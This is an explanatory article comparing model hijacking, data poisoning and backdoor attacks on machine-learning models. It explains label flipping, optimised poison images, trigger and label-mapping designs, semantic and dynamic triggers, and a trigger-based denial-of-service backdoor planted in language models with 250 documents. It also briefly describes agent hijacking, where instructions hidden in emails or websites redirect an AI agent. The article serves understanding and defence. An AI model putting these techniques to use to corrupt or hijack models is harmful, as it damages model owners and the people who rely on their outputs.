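# How model hijacking differs from data poisoning and backdoor attacks

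## What the three attacks have in common

Data poisoning, backdoor attacks and model hijacking are all training-time attacks, which take place before a machine-learning model is finished. An outsider changes what the model learns, usually by slipping examples into its training data, and the owner then uses the model without knowing it was changed. Some attackers want the model to do its job badly. Others want it to give an answer of their choosing whenever a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. A hijacker wants the model to keep doing the owner's job while also doing a second one that benefits the hijacker.

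Most of the research that compares the three concerns classifiers, and the comparison depends on a few facts about how an owner trains one.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a list that the owner fixed in advance. A classifier for ten kinds of object therefore assigns one of those ten labels even to a picture of something else.

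Inside, the model computes one raw score per label, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $o_1, \dots, o_k$ into probabilities,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{e^{o_1} + \dots + e^{o_k}},$$

and the label with the highest probability is the model's answer.

To train the model, the owner needs examples, each an input paired with a label, and a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit those labels. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is derived in the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* in Dive into Deep Learning. For an example with label $y$, it equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the listed label. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards zero. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to reduce the average loss over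 the training set.

The owner keeps a test set out of training and uses it to measure accuracy. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* defines accuracy as the share of examples whose top-scoring label is the true one.

Two features of this procedure make it vulnerable to attack. First, the loss depends only on inputs and labels, so a stranger's falsely labeled example gets the same weight in training as a correctly labeled one. Second, test accuracy covers only the kinds of input in the test set, so a good score on a test set without handwritten digits is no evidence of what the model does with digits.

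### How outsiders reach the training data

Few owners produce all their training data. Many collect it from the web. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Some owners hand the training to a company with more computing power, and whoever runs the code there can attack the model without touching the data.

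Other model owners download a ready-made dataset. *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies owners who adapt a pre-trained model using a small synthetic dataset that someone else has distilled from a large one. The adversary prepares this dataset but knows nothing about the victim's model and takes no part in the training run.

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train copies of a shared model on their own private data and send only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. The server averages the changes into the shared model and sends the updated model out for another round.

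The simplest case to analyse is the one where the adversary only adds examples. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, write the poisoned dataset as

$$D_p = D_m \,\|\, D,$$

where D is the clean data, $D_m$ is the malicious data and the bars mean that the owner trains on the two joined together. The formula covers all three attacks, and all the differences between them are inside $D_m$. It does not fit every case equally well. The victim in the scenario of Shi and colleagues trains only on the adversary's dataset, so there is no separate clean part to compare it with.

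### Same access, different objectives

Model hijacking, like data poisoning and backdoor attacks, assumes that the attacker can poison the training dataset, according to the paper by Salem, Backes and Zhang that introduced it. The attacker does not need to know the model's architecture or parameters. Section 3.2 of the paper, which was presented at the NDSS security symposium in April 2022, compares the three attacks, and later papers on hijacking mostly repeat that comparison.

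On this account, the attacks differ in their objectives, though the categories overlap. In data poisoning, the adversary tries to raise the model's error rate. In a backdoor attack, the adversary can tie a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image, to a label chosen beforehand. In hijacking, the adversary gets the model to perform a different task, possibly unrelated to the original one, and tries to keep the owner from noticing. Salem and colleagues say that a backdoor attack can also aim to raise the error rate, and that one can regard a backdoor as a specific instance of hijacking.

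The three attacks need the same access only at the training stage. An availability attacker, who wants to lower the model's accuracy, needs no further access once the poisoned examples are in the training data. A backdoor attacker still has to get the trigger into the finished model's input, which is why NIST lists control of both training data and test inputs among the requirements for a backdoor. A hijacker has to query the finished model and read its answers to use it for the second task. A model that outsiders cannot query is therefore a poor target for hijacking, though they could still lower its accuracy by poisoning its training data.

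Access to the data is also not always enough. Salem and colleagues say that hijacking works in any setting vulnerable to data poisoning, such as federated learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, using a simulation with 50 clients, of whom the server picked five in each of 200 rounds. One malicious client tried to make a model for photographs of everyday objects recognise handwritten digits. Hijacking by data poisoning had a success rate of only about 10%, the same as guessing. It did no better when the adversary scaled up its parameter changes to offset the server's averaging.

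Li and colleagues attribute this to the honest clients, whose continued training washes out the planted task. Their set-up favoured that outcome, since the adversary attacked at round 150 and the server received only honest updates after that. An adversary who poisoned the last few rounds might do better. Even so, the result is a good reason to read "same access" as describing only what the adversary can touch, not whether all three attacks will work.

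### One dataset, three adversaries

To compare the three attacks, suppose an owner wants a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The owner trains on 50,000 of them, 5,000 per class, and tests on the other 10,000.

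Suppose an adversary adds 10,000 images. The training set grows to 60,000 images, of which 16.7% are the adversary's. Three different adversaries could use those 10,000 images as follows.

| Adversary | The 10,000 added images | Their labels | What the adversary hopes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability attacker | Ordinary photographs of the ten kinds of object | Wrong ones, such as "frog" on a truck | Many errors on ordinary photographs |
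| Backdoor attacker | Photographs with a white square in the corner | "Airplane" on every image | The answer "airplane" whenever the square is present |
| Hijacker | Handwritten digits | Class i for digit i | A working digit reader |

The classifier can only answer with the owner's ten labels, so the hijacker has to reuse them for digits. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes from 0 to 9 in the order above, so the hijacker labels a handwritten 0 as "airplane", a 3 as "cat" and a 9 as "truck". This private pairing of digits with classes is the label mapping. Later, when the hijacker submits a digit and the model answers "cat", the hijacker reads the answer as 3. Any other pairing would work as long as the hijacker used it consistently.

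The numbers are realistic for hijacking. Salem and colleagues varied the amount of malicious data and found that 10,000 digits were enough to hijack a CIFAR-10 model, although they first disguised the digits as CIFAR-10 photographs, a step called camouflage. The hijacker in the table skips this step, so anyone who scrolled through the training set would find the digits at once.

To the training procedure the three poisoned datasets look alike. Each has 60,000 images with labels from the same list of ten, and the owner runs the same code on it. Because the loss is an average over examples, the quantity that the optimiser brings down is in every case

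$$L(D_p) = \tfrac{5}{6}\,L(D) + \tfrac{1}{6}\,L(D_m).$$

The attacks differ in whether one model can make both terms small. For the availability attacker's images the two terms conflict, because the clean data has trucks under "truck" and the malicious data has similar trucks under "frog". A model can satisfy both only by memorising individual images, and any worsening on the clean term benefits the attacker. The white square and the digits cause much less conflict. No clean photograph looks like a handwritten 3, so a model with spare capacity can learn to label both cats and 3s as "cat". A model can therefore learn a backdoor or a hijacking task with little loss of ordinary performance.

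All three adversaries in the example also choose the labels of their images, which real adversaries cannot always do. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but anti-virus software labels it. Attacks under this restriction are called clean-label poisoning. None of the three schemes in the table would work under it without changes.

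### Utility and attack success rate

Papers on backdoors and hijacking usually report two numbers. The first, utility, is the attacked model's accuracy on clean test data for the original task, compared with that of a model the owner trained without interference. In the example, this means running both models on the 10,000 test photographs.

The comparison is essential because a model can have low accuracy without having been attacked. One of the clean models that Li and colleagues trained, on a harder dataset with 100 classes, scored 44.7%, which might look like the result of an attack to someone who saw only that figure.

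The second number is the attack success rate, whose meaning depends on the attack. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered inputs that get the chosen output. A tester could put the white square on the 9,000 test photographs that do not show airplanes and count how often the model answers "airplane". Including real airplanes would inflate the count, because "airplane" is the right answer for them. For hijacking, the rate is accuracy on the hijacking task. The tester gives the model handwritten digits it has not seen, translates each answer back through the label mapping and counts the correct ones.

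A 99% success rate therefore means different things for backdoors and hijacking. In a backdoor experiment, it shows that the trigger almost always produces the one label the attacker chose. In a hijacking experiment, it shows that the model can tell ten digits apart, which is a much richer ability, and random guessing would score 10%. An availability attack has no separate success rate, because its success is measured by the drop in the model's utility.

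### Two words with more than one meaning

"Poisoning" can mean either the method of inserting or altering training data, which all three adversaries in the example use, or the aim of damaging the model's accuracy. Salem and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They say that their hijacker "performs data poisoning", and later that the goal of data poisoning is to jeopardise the target model's accuracy. Together, the two statements would imply that hijacking is an attempt to damage the model, which is the opposite of what they mean.

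Other sources define poisoning differently. The hijacking paper *Vera Verto* (2024) calls lower utility "one widespread target" of poisoning attacks, which leaves room for other aims. *Two-in-One* (2023), which extends hijacking to text generators, counts an attack as data poisoning whether it makes the model worse on every class or on a single one. NIST has the broadest definition and applies "poisoning" to any adversarial attack during the training stage. This includes backdoors and model poisoning, where the adversary alters the parameters directly and may never touch the data. NIST calls the accuracy-lowering kind "availability poisoning", which is the safer term wherever the aim matters, because "poisoning" alone indicates at most how the adversary gained access to the model.

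"Hijacking" is the easier word to misread, because its most common use today has nothing to do with training. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) used "goal hijacking" for an attack on the language model GPT-3 that works through the text a user types. A related problem is now called agent hijacking. According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the attacker hides instructions in an email, a file or a website, and an AI agent that reads them while working for a user carries out the attacker's task. In a contest described in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people attacked 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

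Agent hijacking is easily confused with model hijacking because both make someone else's system do a job the attacker chose, and the literature on both reports an "attack success rate". For agents, that is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the planted task. But the mechanisms have little in common. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) classifies what it calls "instruction hijacking" as an attack through the prompt, on a model already in use, whose effect ends with the session. It classifies data poisoning and backdoors as attacks through the data, during learning, with a lasting effect. Model hijacking by poisoned data belongs in the second group because the hijacker's digit reader is in the model's parameters, where it remains available across sessions to anyone who knows the label mapping.

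Not every attack called "model hijacking" targets training. After data poisoning failed, Li and colleagues left the shared model unchanged and instead added to each digit a pattern of pixels that makes the model treat it as one of its own classes. That raised the success rate from about 10% to 92.75%. *SnatchML* (2024) also leaves the victim model unchanged and uses distinctions the model already learned from clean data. Both attacks let the adversary use someone else's model for a second task, as Salem and colleagues intended, but a search of the training data would find no malicious examples.

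## Checking for lost accuracy: data poisoning

An availability attacker wants the finished model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, usually so that nobody can rely on it. NIST gives an early example from 2008, when researchers attacked spam filters with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails. A filter trained on these messages learned to associate ordinary words with spam and blocked more real mail, which is likely to make users switch it off.

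In the hijacking papers, data poisoning means an attack that lowers a model's accuracy, so the natural check is whether accuracy has fallen. The usefulness of this check depends on how hard it is for an attacker to lower accuracy and on what else can lower it.

### The attacker's objective

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(D; θ) for the average loss on a dataset D of a model with those parameters. The attacker looks for the malicious data $D_m$ that solves

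$$\max_{D_m}\; L(D_{\text{test}};\,\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D_m \,\|\, D;\,\theta).$$

The right-hand part is the owner's training run, which finds the parameters that best fit the combined dataset. The left-hand part is the attacker's choice of data, within a limit on how much the attacker can add. Attackers rarely have the owner's test set, so in practice they maximise the loss on their own validation set, drawn from similar data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write the objective in this form in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning.

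This is a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation because the malicious data affects the test loss only through θ*. The attacker has to train a model on a candidate dataset to find out how good it is, and train again after every change. The two levels also conflict, since the owner minimises the loss on one sample of ordinary data while the attacker maximises it on another. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact problem as intractable for deep neural networks. Attackers therefore take shortcuts, and the one that takes the least computation is to skip the optimisation and put false labels on ordinary examples.

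### Label flipping

In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels of the inputs. The availability attacker in the running example mislabels 10,000 photographs of objects and adds them to the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The damage depends heavily on which false labels the attacker picks.

Suppose the attacker adds 1,000 photographs per class and gives each one a random wrong label. The training set then has 5,000 trucks labelled "truck" and 1,000 spread over the other nine labels, about 111 under each. A model that cannot tell the mislabelled trucks from the others minimises its cross-entropy loss by giving "truck" a probability of 5,000/6,000, or 83%, and each wrong label about 2%. "Truck" is still the top answer, so accuracy on clean photographs does not fall. But the loss on them rises from near zero to $-\log(5/6) \approx 0.18$, so the attacker has made progress by the formula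 above.

Now suppose that all 10,000 added photographs show trucks and are labeled "frog". They outnumber the correctly labeled trucks two to one, so the model learns to call trucks frogs. Accuracy falls by up to ten percentage points, because a tenth of the test photographs show trucks. Slightly more than 5,000 images would have been enough, but the remaining images are too few to outnumber the correctly labeled images of a second class. On this simple count, an attacker who supplies a sixth of the training data can ruin accuracy on one class in ten. NIST also warns that label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned data.

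Real models fall short of this ideal because some are too simple to fit the data well and others memorise individual false labels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) randomly flipped 5, 10 or 20% of the labels in training sets of 8,000 small images. With 20% false labels, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.05% to 83.00% on handwritten digits. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94.00%.

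An attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip. Finding the best set is NP-hard, according to Cinà and colleagues, so attackers rely on approximations. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker picks flips during training to push the parameter updates in a harmful direction. Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to lower accuracy or make training unstable.

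### The 2012 attack on support vector machines

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) is the best-known early attempt at the optimisation itself. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that has the widest possible margin on each side. Only the training points at the margin or on the wrong side of it determine the boundary's position, so a single well-placed point can move it.

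The authors trained SVMs to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, using only 100 training images. Their attack starts by copying a 7 and labeling it "1". It then retrains the SVM with this image included, calculates which small change to the pixels would most increase the loss on 500 validation images, and makes that change. It repeats these steps until further changes barely increase the loss. By the end, the lower stroke of the 7 has straightened and looks more like a 1.

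In the runs the paper shows for three pairs of digits, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started from a plain label flip, which did much less damage, so most of the effect came from optimising the pixels.

The one-image result is easy to overrate. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), explains that it was the best of five attempts. When the researchers averaged over many random training sets and allowed several poisoned images, the attacker needed at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the training data and controls the labels. Biggio and colleagues call knowing the training data a generally unrealistic assumption, but defend it as a way to find the worst case.

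Larger models made the optimisation harder. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, found a way to trace the effect of a poisoned example through training with less computation. By poisoning less than 6% of the training data, they almost doubled the error of a logistic regression classifier. Neural networks were less affected, and in 2022 Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether such attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practice. The clean-label attacks that lowered deep networks' accuracy required altering a high fraction of the training set.

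### How much poison current models tolerate

For language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how quickly general quality declines. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a fraction ε of the training text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so higher is worse. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

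$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

Under a law of this kind, any amount of poison does some harm. The exponent a determines how much a small amount matters, and a simple argument suggests that it should be 2. A little poison shifts the best-fitting parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small shift away from there raises it in proportion to the square of the shift. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter.

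Halder and colleagues prove this for smooth losses, but the exponents in their own training runs were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, which breaks the smoothness assumption. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis for real language models.

Both C and a rose with model size. Heavy poisoning therefore damages larger models more, though the higher exponent also makes the damage shrink faster as the poison rate falls. The experiments used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do, because the aim was general damage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents an attacker needs for a backdoor barely grows with the dataset. An attacker who wants to make a language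 model worse at everything has to poison much more data.

### Broader definitions of poisoning

Cinà and colleagues use "poisoning" about as broadly as NIST, whose classification draws on theirs. Both include targeted poisoning, a category that the hijacking papers lack.

| What the adversary wants | Salem and colleagues | Cinà and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| More errors on ordinary inputs | Data poisoning | Indiscriminate poisoning | Availability poisoning |
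| A wrong answer on a few chosen inputs | No category | Targeted poisoning | Targeted poisoning |
| A chosen answer when a trigger is present | Backdoor attack | Backdoor poisoning | Backdoor poisoning |
| A second task | Model hijacking | No category | No category |

Both taxonomies first classify attacks by the kind of harm they do. An attack on availability makes the system unusable for legitimate users, while an attack on integrity leaves it working but corrupts particular outputs. Targeted and backdoor poisoning are attacks on integrity. Hijacking fits neither category well, because the system still works and gives the owner's users correct answers.

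Japan's AI Safety Institute sorts attacks by technique instead. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) group NIST's availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning, along with the clean-label versions, under the single heading "data poisoning". They criticize NIST's scheme for listing the same attack in several places. Their scheme is simpler, but it does not record what the attacker wanted.

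### Targeted poisoning

The three-way scheme has a gap at the second row of the table, targeted poisoning. In this attack, the adversary wants the model to misclassify one or a few particular inputs and behave normally otherwise. The attacker's objective is now to minimise the loss on clean validation data together with the loss on the target inputs under the attacker's chosen labels. This goal largely stops conflicting with the owner's.

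The standard example comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018), in which a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, so it cannot add a trigger to them, and a filter that blocked every email would reveal the attack.

Their method needs no false labels. The attacker picks a target image t, say a photograph of a fish that the model will meet after training, and a base image b, say a photograph of a dog. The attacker then computes a poison image

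$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2,$$

where f(x) is the network's internal description of an image just before its final layer. The second term keeps the poison looking like the dog, so an honest labeler labels it "dog". The first term brings it close to the fish in the network's internal description. When the owner trains the final layer, the boundary shifts to put the poison image on the dog side, and the fish beside it usually ends up there too.

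Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pre-trained network whose final layer they retrained to separate dogs from fish, using 900 clean images of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a single poison image and a different test image as the target. The model misclassified the target every time. This 100% success rate is a share of separate attacks, not of inputs to a single model. Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 at most. The target accounts for less than 0.1 of a point of that drop, since it is one of 1,099 test images.

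The perfect score depended heavily on the set-up. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. When the researchers trained all the layers of a different network on CIFAR-10, a single poison image was not enough, because training also changed the early layers so that the network could tell the poison from the target. The researchers then used 50 poison images, each with a faint overlay of the target, and made the model classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In both experiments the attacker knew the model's parameters. *MetaPoison* later made clean-label attacks work on networks trained from scratch.

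This attack doesn't fit any of the three categories, because general accuracy barely changes, the target image is unaltered, and the model has learned no new task. Calling the target image its own trigger doesn't help, since a trigger is useful because the attacker can add it to other inputs, and this attack works on only one photograph. Targeted poisoning is the best label, although the paper confusingly says that the target gains a "backdoor" into the wrong class.

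Some attacks target a whole group of images, rather than one image or all of them. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 labels, 0.5% of the training set, led a vehicle classifier to label 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, and misclassifying an entire class cannot lower accuracy by more than that class's share of the test set. The unchanged accuracy is still puzzling, because getting nearly all trucks wrong should have lowered it by almost three points. The clean model may have already misclassified many trucks, or chance differences between training runs may have hidden the loss. *Two-in-One* would count damage to a single class as data poisoning, whereas by NIST's definitions it is closer to targeted poisoning.

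### What a drop in accuracy shows

A drop in accuracy means that a model scores lower than a comparison model on a test set, and either the comparison model or the test set can mislead. Researchers who add the poison themselves can train the comparison model on clean data. A victim who cannot separate the poison from the rest of the data has to compare with an earlier version of the model or with one trained on a small trusted dataset. The test set may be poisoned too. If the owner in the running example had set aside test images at random from all 60,000, about a sixth of their labels would be false, and a model that recognised every object correctly would score only about 83%.

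Chance matters most when the drop is small. For a model with accuracy p on n test inputs, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Khan and Abusaqer used 2,000 test images, so an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. They also trained each model with only one random seed. On their second dataset, images of clothing, the random forest lost 0.7 points with 5% false labels and only 0.2 with 20%, which is hard to explain except by chance. Logistic regression lost seven points, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance.

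Even a large drop in accuracy can be accidental. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) tested 23 models and found that reversing the characters in 25% of the fine-tuning data made them fail almost completely. A faulty text-processing script could reverse characters in the same way. Randomly scattered false labels are also weak evidence of intent, because careless annotators produce them too. False labels are more suspicious when they are concentrated in one direction, such as trucks labeled "frog", or when they all come from one contributor.

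The other two adversaries try to avoid a drop in accuracy but do not always succeed. In the experiments of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), backdoors planted with 1–5% poison left clean accuracy unchanged. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoors also usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but one of them, in a linear SVM with 20% poison, lowered it by 3.3 points. That drop was more than four times the largest that label flipping, an availability attack, caused in their random forests, so anyone judging by the size of the drop would have mistaken the backdoor for the availability attack.

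The absence of a drop in accuracy is also weak evidence that the training data is clean. NIST says that availability attacks are usually visible in standard performance metrics, but that is almost true by definition, since an availability attack that does not lower performance has failed. The malicious data from a failed attack may still be there, and it may do more damage when the owner trains a different kind of model on it. Some availability attacks do not affect accuracy at all. Cinà and colleagues describe "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer. Hijackers aim to match or improve the model's original accuracy, so an owner who looks only at the test score may see no change, or even an improvement.

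## Checking for a trigger: backdoor attacks

An ordinary test set usually has no triggered inputs, so a backdoor may not lower the owner's test score. A tester who suspects a particular trigger can add it to some inputs and compare the model's answers with and without it. The result can be hard to interpret, because attackers can plant rules more complicated than a single trigger that produces a single label.

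### How a trigger becomes tied to a label

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first backdoor attack in deep learning, according to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). Gu and colleagues imagined an owner who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it scores well on held-out data. The attacker runs the training and so has more access than in the running example, but the attack consists mostly of poisoned data.

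Their simplest target was a network that classifies handwritten digits. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and adds it to copies of some training images. The attacker then changes the label of each copy, say from 3 to 7, and trains the network on the originals and the copies together. An original 3 and its copy differ only in the corner pixel, so the network can get a low loss on both only by using that pixel. The corner is dark in every clean image, so this rule has almost no effect on the network's accuracy on ordinary digits. After training, if the attacker adds the pixel to a new 3, the network classifies it as a 7.

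Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unattacked network's. On triggered images, at most 0.09% of the answers differed from the label the attacker wanted.

They then attacked a detector for US traffic signs with three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the triggered stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

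Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without an attack and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% with the three backdoors, which Gu and colleagues consider comparable. But with the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. An owner who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop, which was much less visible in the average.

### Two functions that describe a backdoor

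Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, describe a backdoor with two functions, B and c. For an image x with true label y, the attacker wants the classifier f to satisfy

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(B(x)) = c(y).$$

B makes the triggered input, for example by painting a white square in the corner, and c sets the label the attacker wants for it. Utility measures how often the left-hand equation holds, and the attack success rate measures how often the right-hand one does. Most kinds of backdoor differ from the basic one in only one of the two functions. For the CIFAR-10 classifier in the running example, they could look like this:

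| Kind of backdoor | What B does | What c asks for |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | Adds a white square | "Airplane" for every image |
| All-to-all | Adds a white square | The next class in the list, such as "cat" for a bird |
| Source-specific | Adds a white square | "Airplane" for trucks, the true label for everything else |
| Dynamic | Adds a pattern that varies | Usually one fixed label |
| Semantic | Nothing, because the trigger is a natural feature such as green paint | "Bird" for green cars |

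Only the all-to-one backdoor and dynamic backdoors with one fixed label fit the narrow definition, in which every triggered input gets the same label. In an all-to-all backdoor, the label depends on the input's true class, so the model has to recognise a bird to label it "cat". Gu and colleagues trained a digit network to label each triggered digit as the next one, so that a 3 was labelled as a 4. The average error was 0.56% on triggered images, measured against this rule, and 0.48% on clean ones.

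### Triggers that work on one class only

Adding the trigger to images of only one class is not enough to create a source-specific backdoor, which works only on images from that class. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added 200 triggered images to a dataset of traffic signs with 43 classes. All 200 came from one class and had the same false label. The model gave that label to 99.6% of the triggered images from the chosen class, but also to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes and 98.7% of random images that had the trigger but no traffic sign. It had learned to recognise the trigger largely independently of the sign.

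To confine the backdoor to one class, Tang and colleagues added "cover" images, which show other classes with the trigger but keep their correct labels. When covers made up 0.1% of the training data, the rate at which the trigger worked outside the source class fell to 12.1%, and at 1% it fell to 4.7%. The backdoor still worked on 97–98% of images from the source class. Gu and colleagues describe no such covers for their 90 digit pairs, so a trigger meant for 3s may have worked on other digits too.

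### Triggers that vary

Researchers use "dynamic" for two different designs. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, vary the trigger's pattern and position, and any of the resulting triggers works on any image. They also built backdoors with a separate set of triggers for each label. An attacker who wants the label "cat" adds a trigger from the "cat" set, whatever the image shows. In the simplest version, each label has its own region of the image, and any random pattern placed there produces that label. Nearly all triggered images got the chosen label, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was about 92%, compared with 92.4% for a model without a backdoor.

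Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, instead give each image its own trigger, designed to work only on that image. A second network computes the trigger pattern from the image, and the attacker trains the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images. On CIFAR-10, 99.32% of images with their own trigger got the attacker's label. When the researchers gave images triggers made for other images, the model still classified 88.16% of them correctly. A tester who found a triggered image and copied its pattern onto other photographs would therefore mostly see correct answers. The attacker has to control the training, so the attack mainly threatens owners who outsource training or download a finished model.

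### Triggers that are already there

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes semantic backdoors, which work on unmodified inputs. One example is a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. In the paper's experiments, one malicious participant could give the shared model 100% accuracy on the backdoor task in a single round by sending parameter changes designed to replace that model outright.

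A backdoor attacker normally needs control over the finished model's inputs, but semantic backdoors are an exception. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine a car that mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use, because every car that passes the advertisement will misread it.

A semantic trigger can also appear in the owner's test set, though usually too rarely to affect accuracy noticeably. If 30 of the 1,000 automobiles in the CIFAR-10 test set were green, a model that classified them all as birds would lose 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, which the owner could easily mistake for random variation.

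Papers use the word "semantic" both for triggers that occur naturally in the input and for some that the attacker adds. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) uses it for natural features, such as green cars. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) includes among its "semantic" triggers sunglasses that image-editing software adds to a photograph of a face. These sunglasses are an ordinary added trigger that looks more natural, and a clean test set would not contain the edited images. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, by Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), has a clearer term for the unmodified case, "identity trigger". In mathematics, the identity function returns its input unchanged.

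### A trigger does not reveal the objective

An attacker can also use a trigger to lower accuracy, which is the aim of availability poisoning. Gu and colleagues did this with one of their traffic-sign models by assigning random wrong labels to signs with the yellow square. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. Accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% for the unattacked model.

Such low accuracy is possible only if the model still recognises the signs and uses the true class to produce a wrong answer. If its answers did not depend on the sign, it would give each label at the same rate whatever the sign was, and its accuracies on the three classes would add up to 100%. They were 0.8%, 0.8% and 1.9%, which add up to 3.5%.

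A trigger's effect can also change after the attack. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US traffic-sign model to recognise five classes of Swedish signs, which removed the attacker's original labels. The trigger still lowered accuracy, from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on triggered ones.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, used a trigger to make language models produce gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

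The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

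This attack uses a trigger to make the models less useful. Souly and colleagues call it a "denial-of-service" backdoor, a name that covers both the aim and the method. If it has to go in one of the three categories, it fits best as a backdoor, because the models write normally without the trigger and a check for lost accuracy would find nothing.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor persists through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so their experiment does not show that it would survive in a finished product. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

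### From fixed labels to whole behaviours

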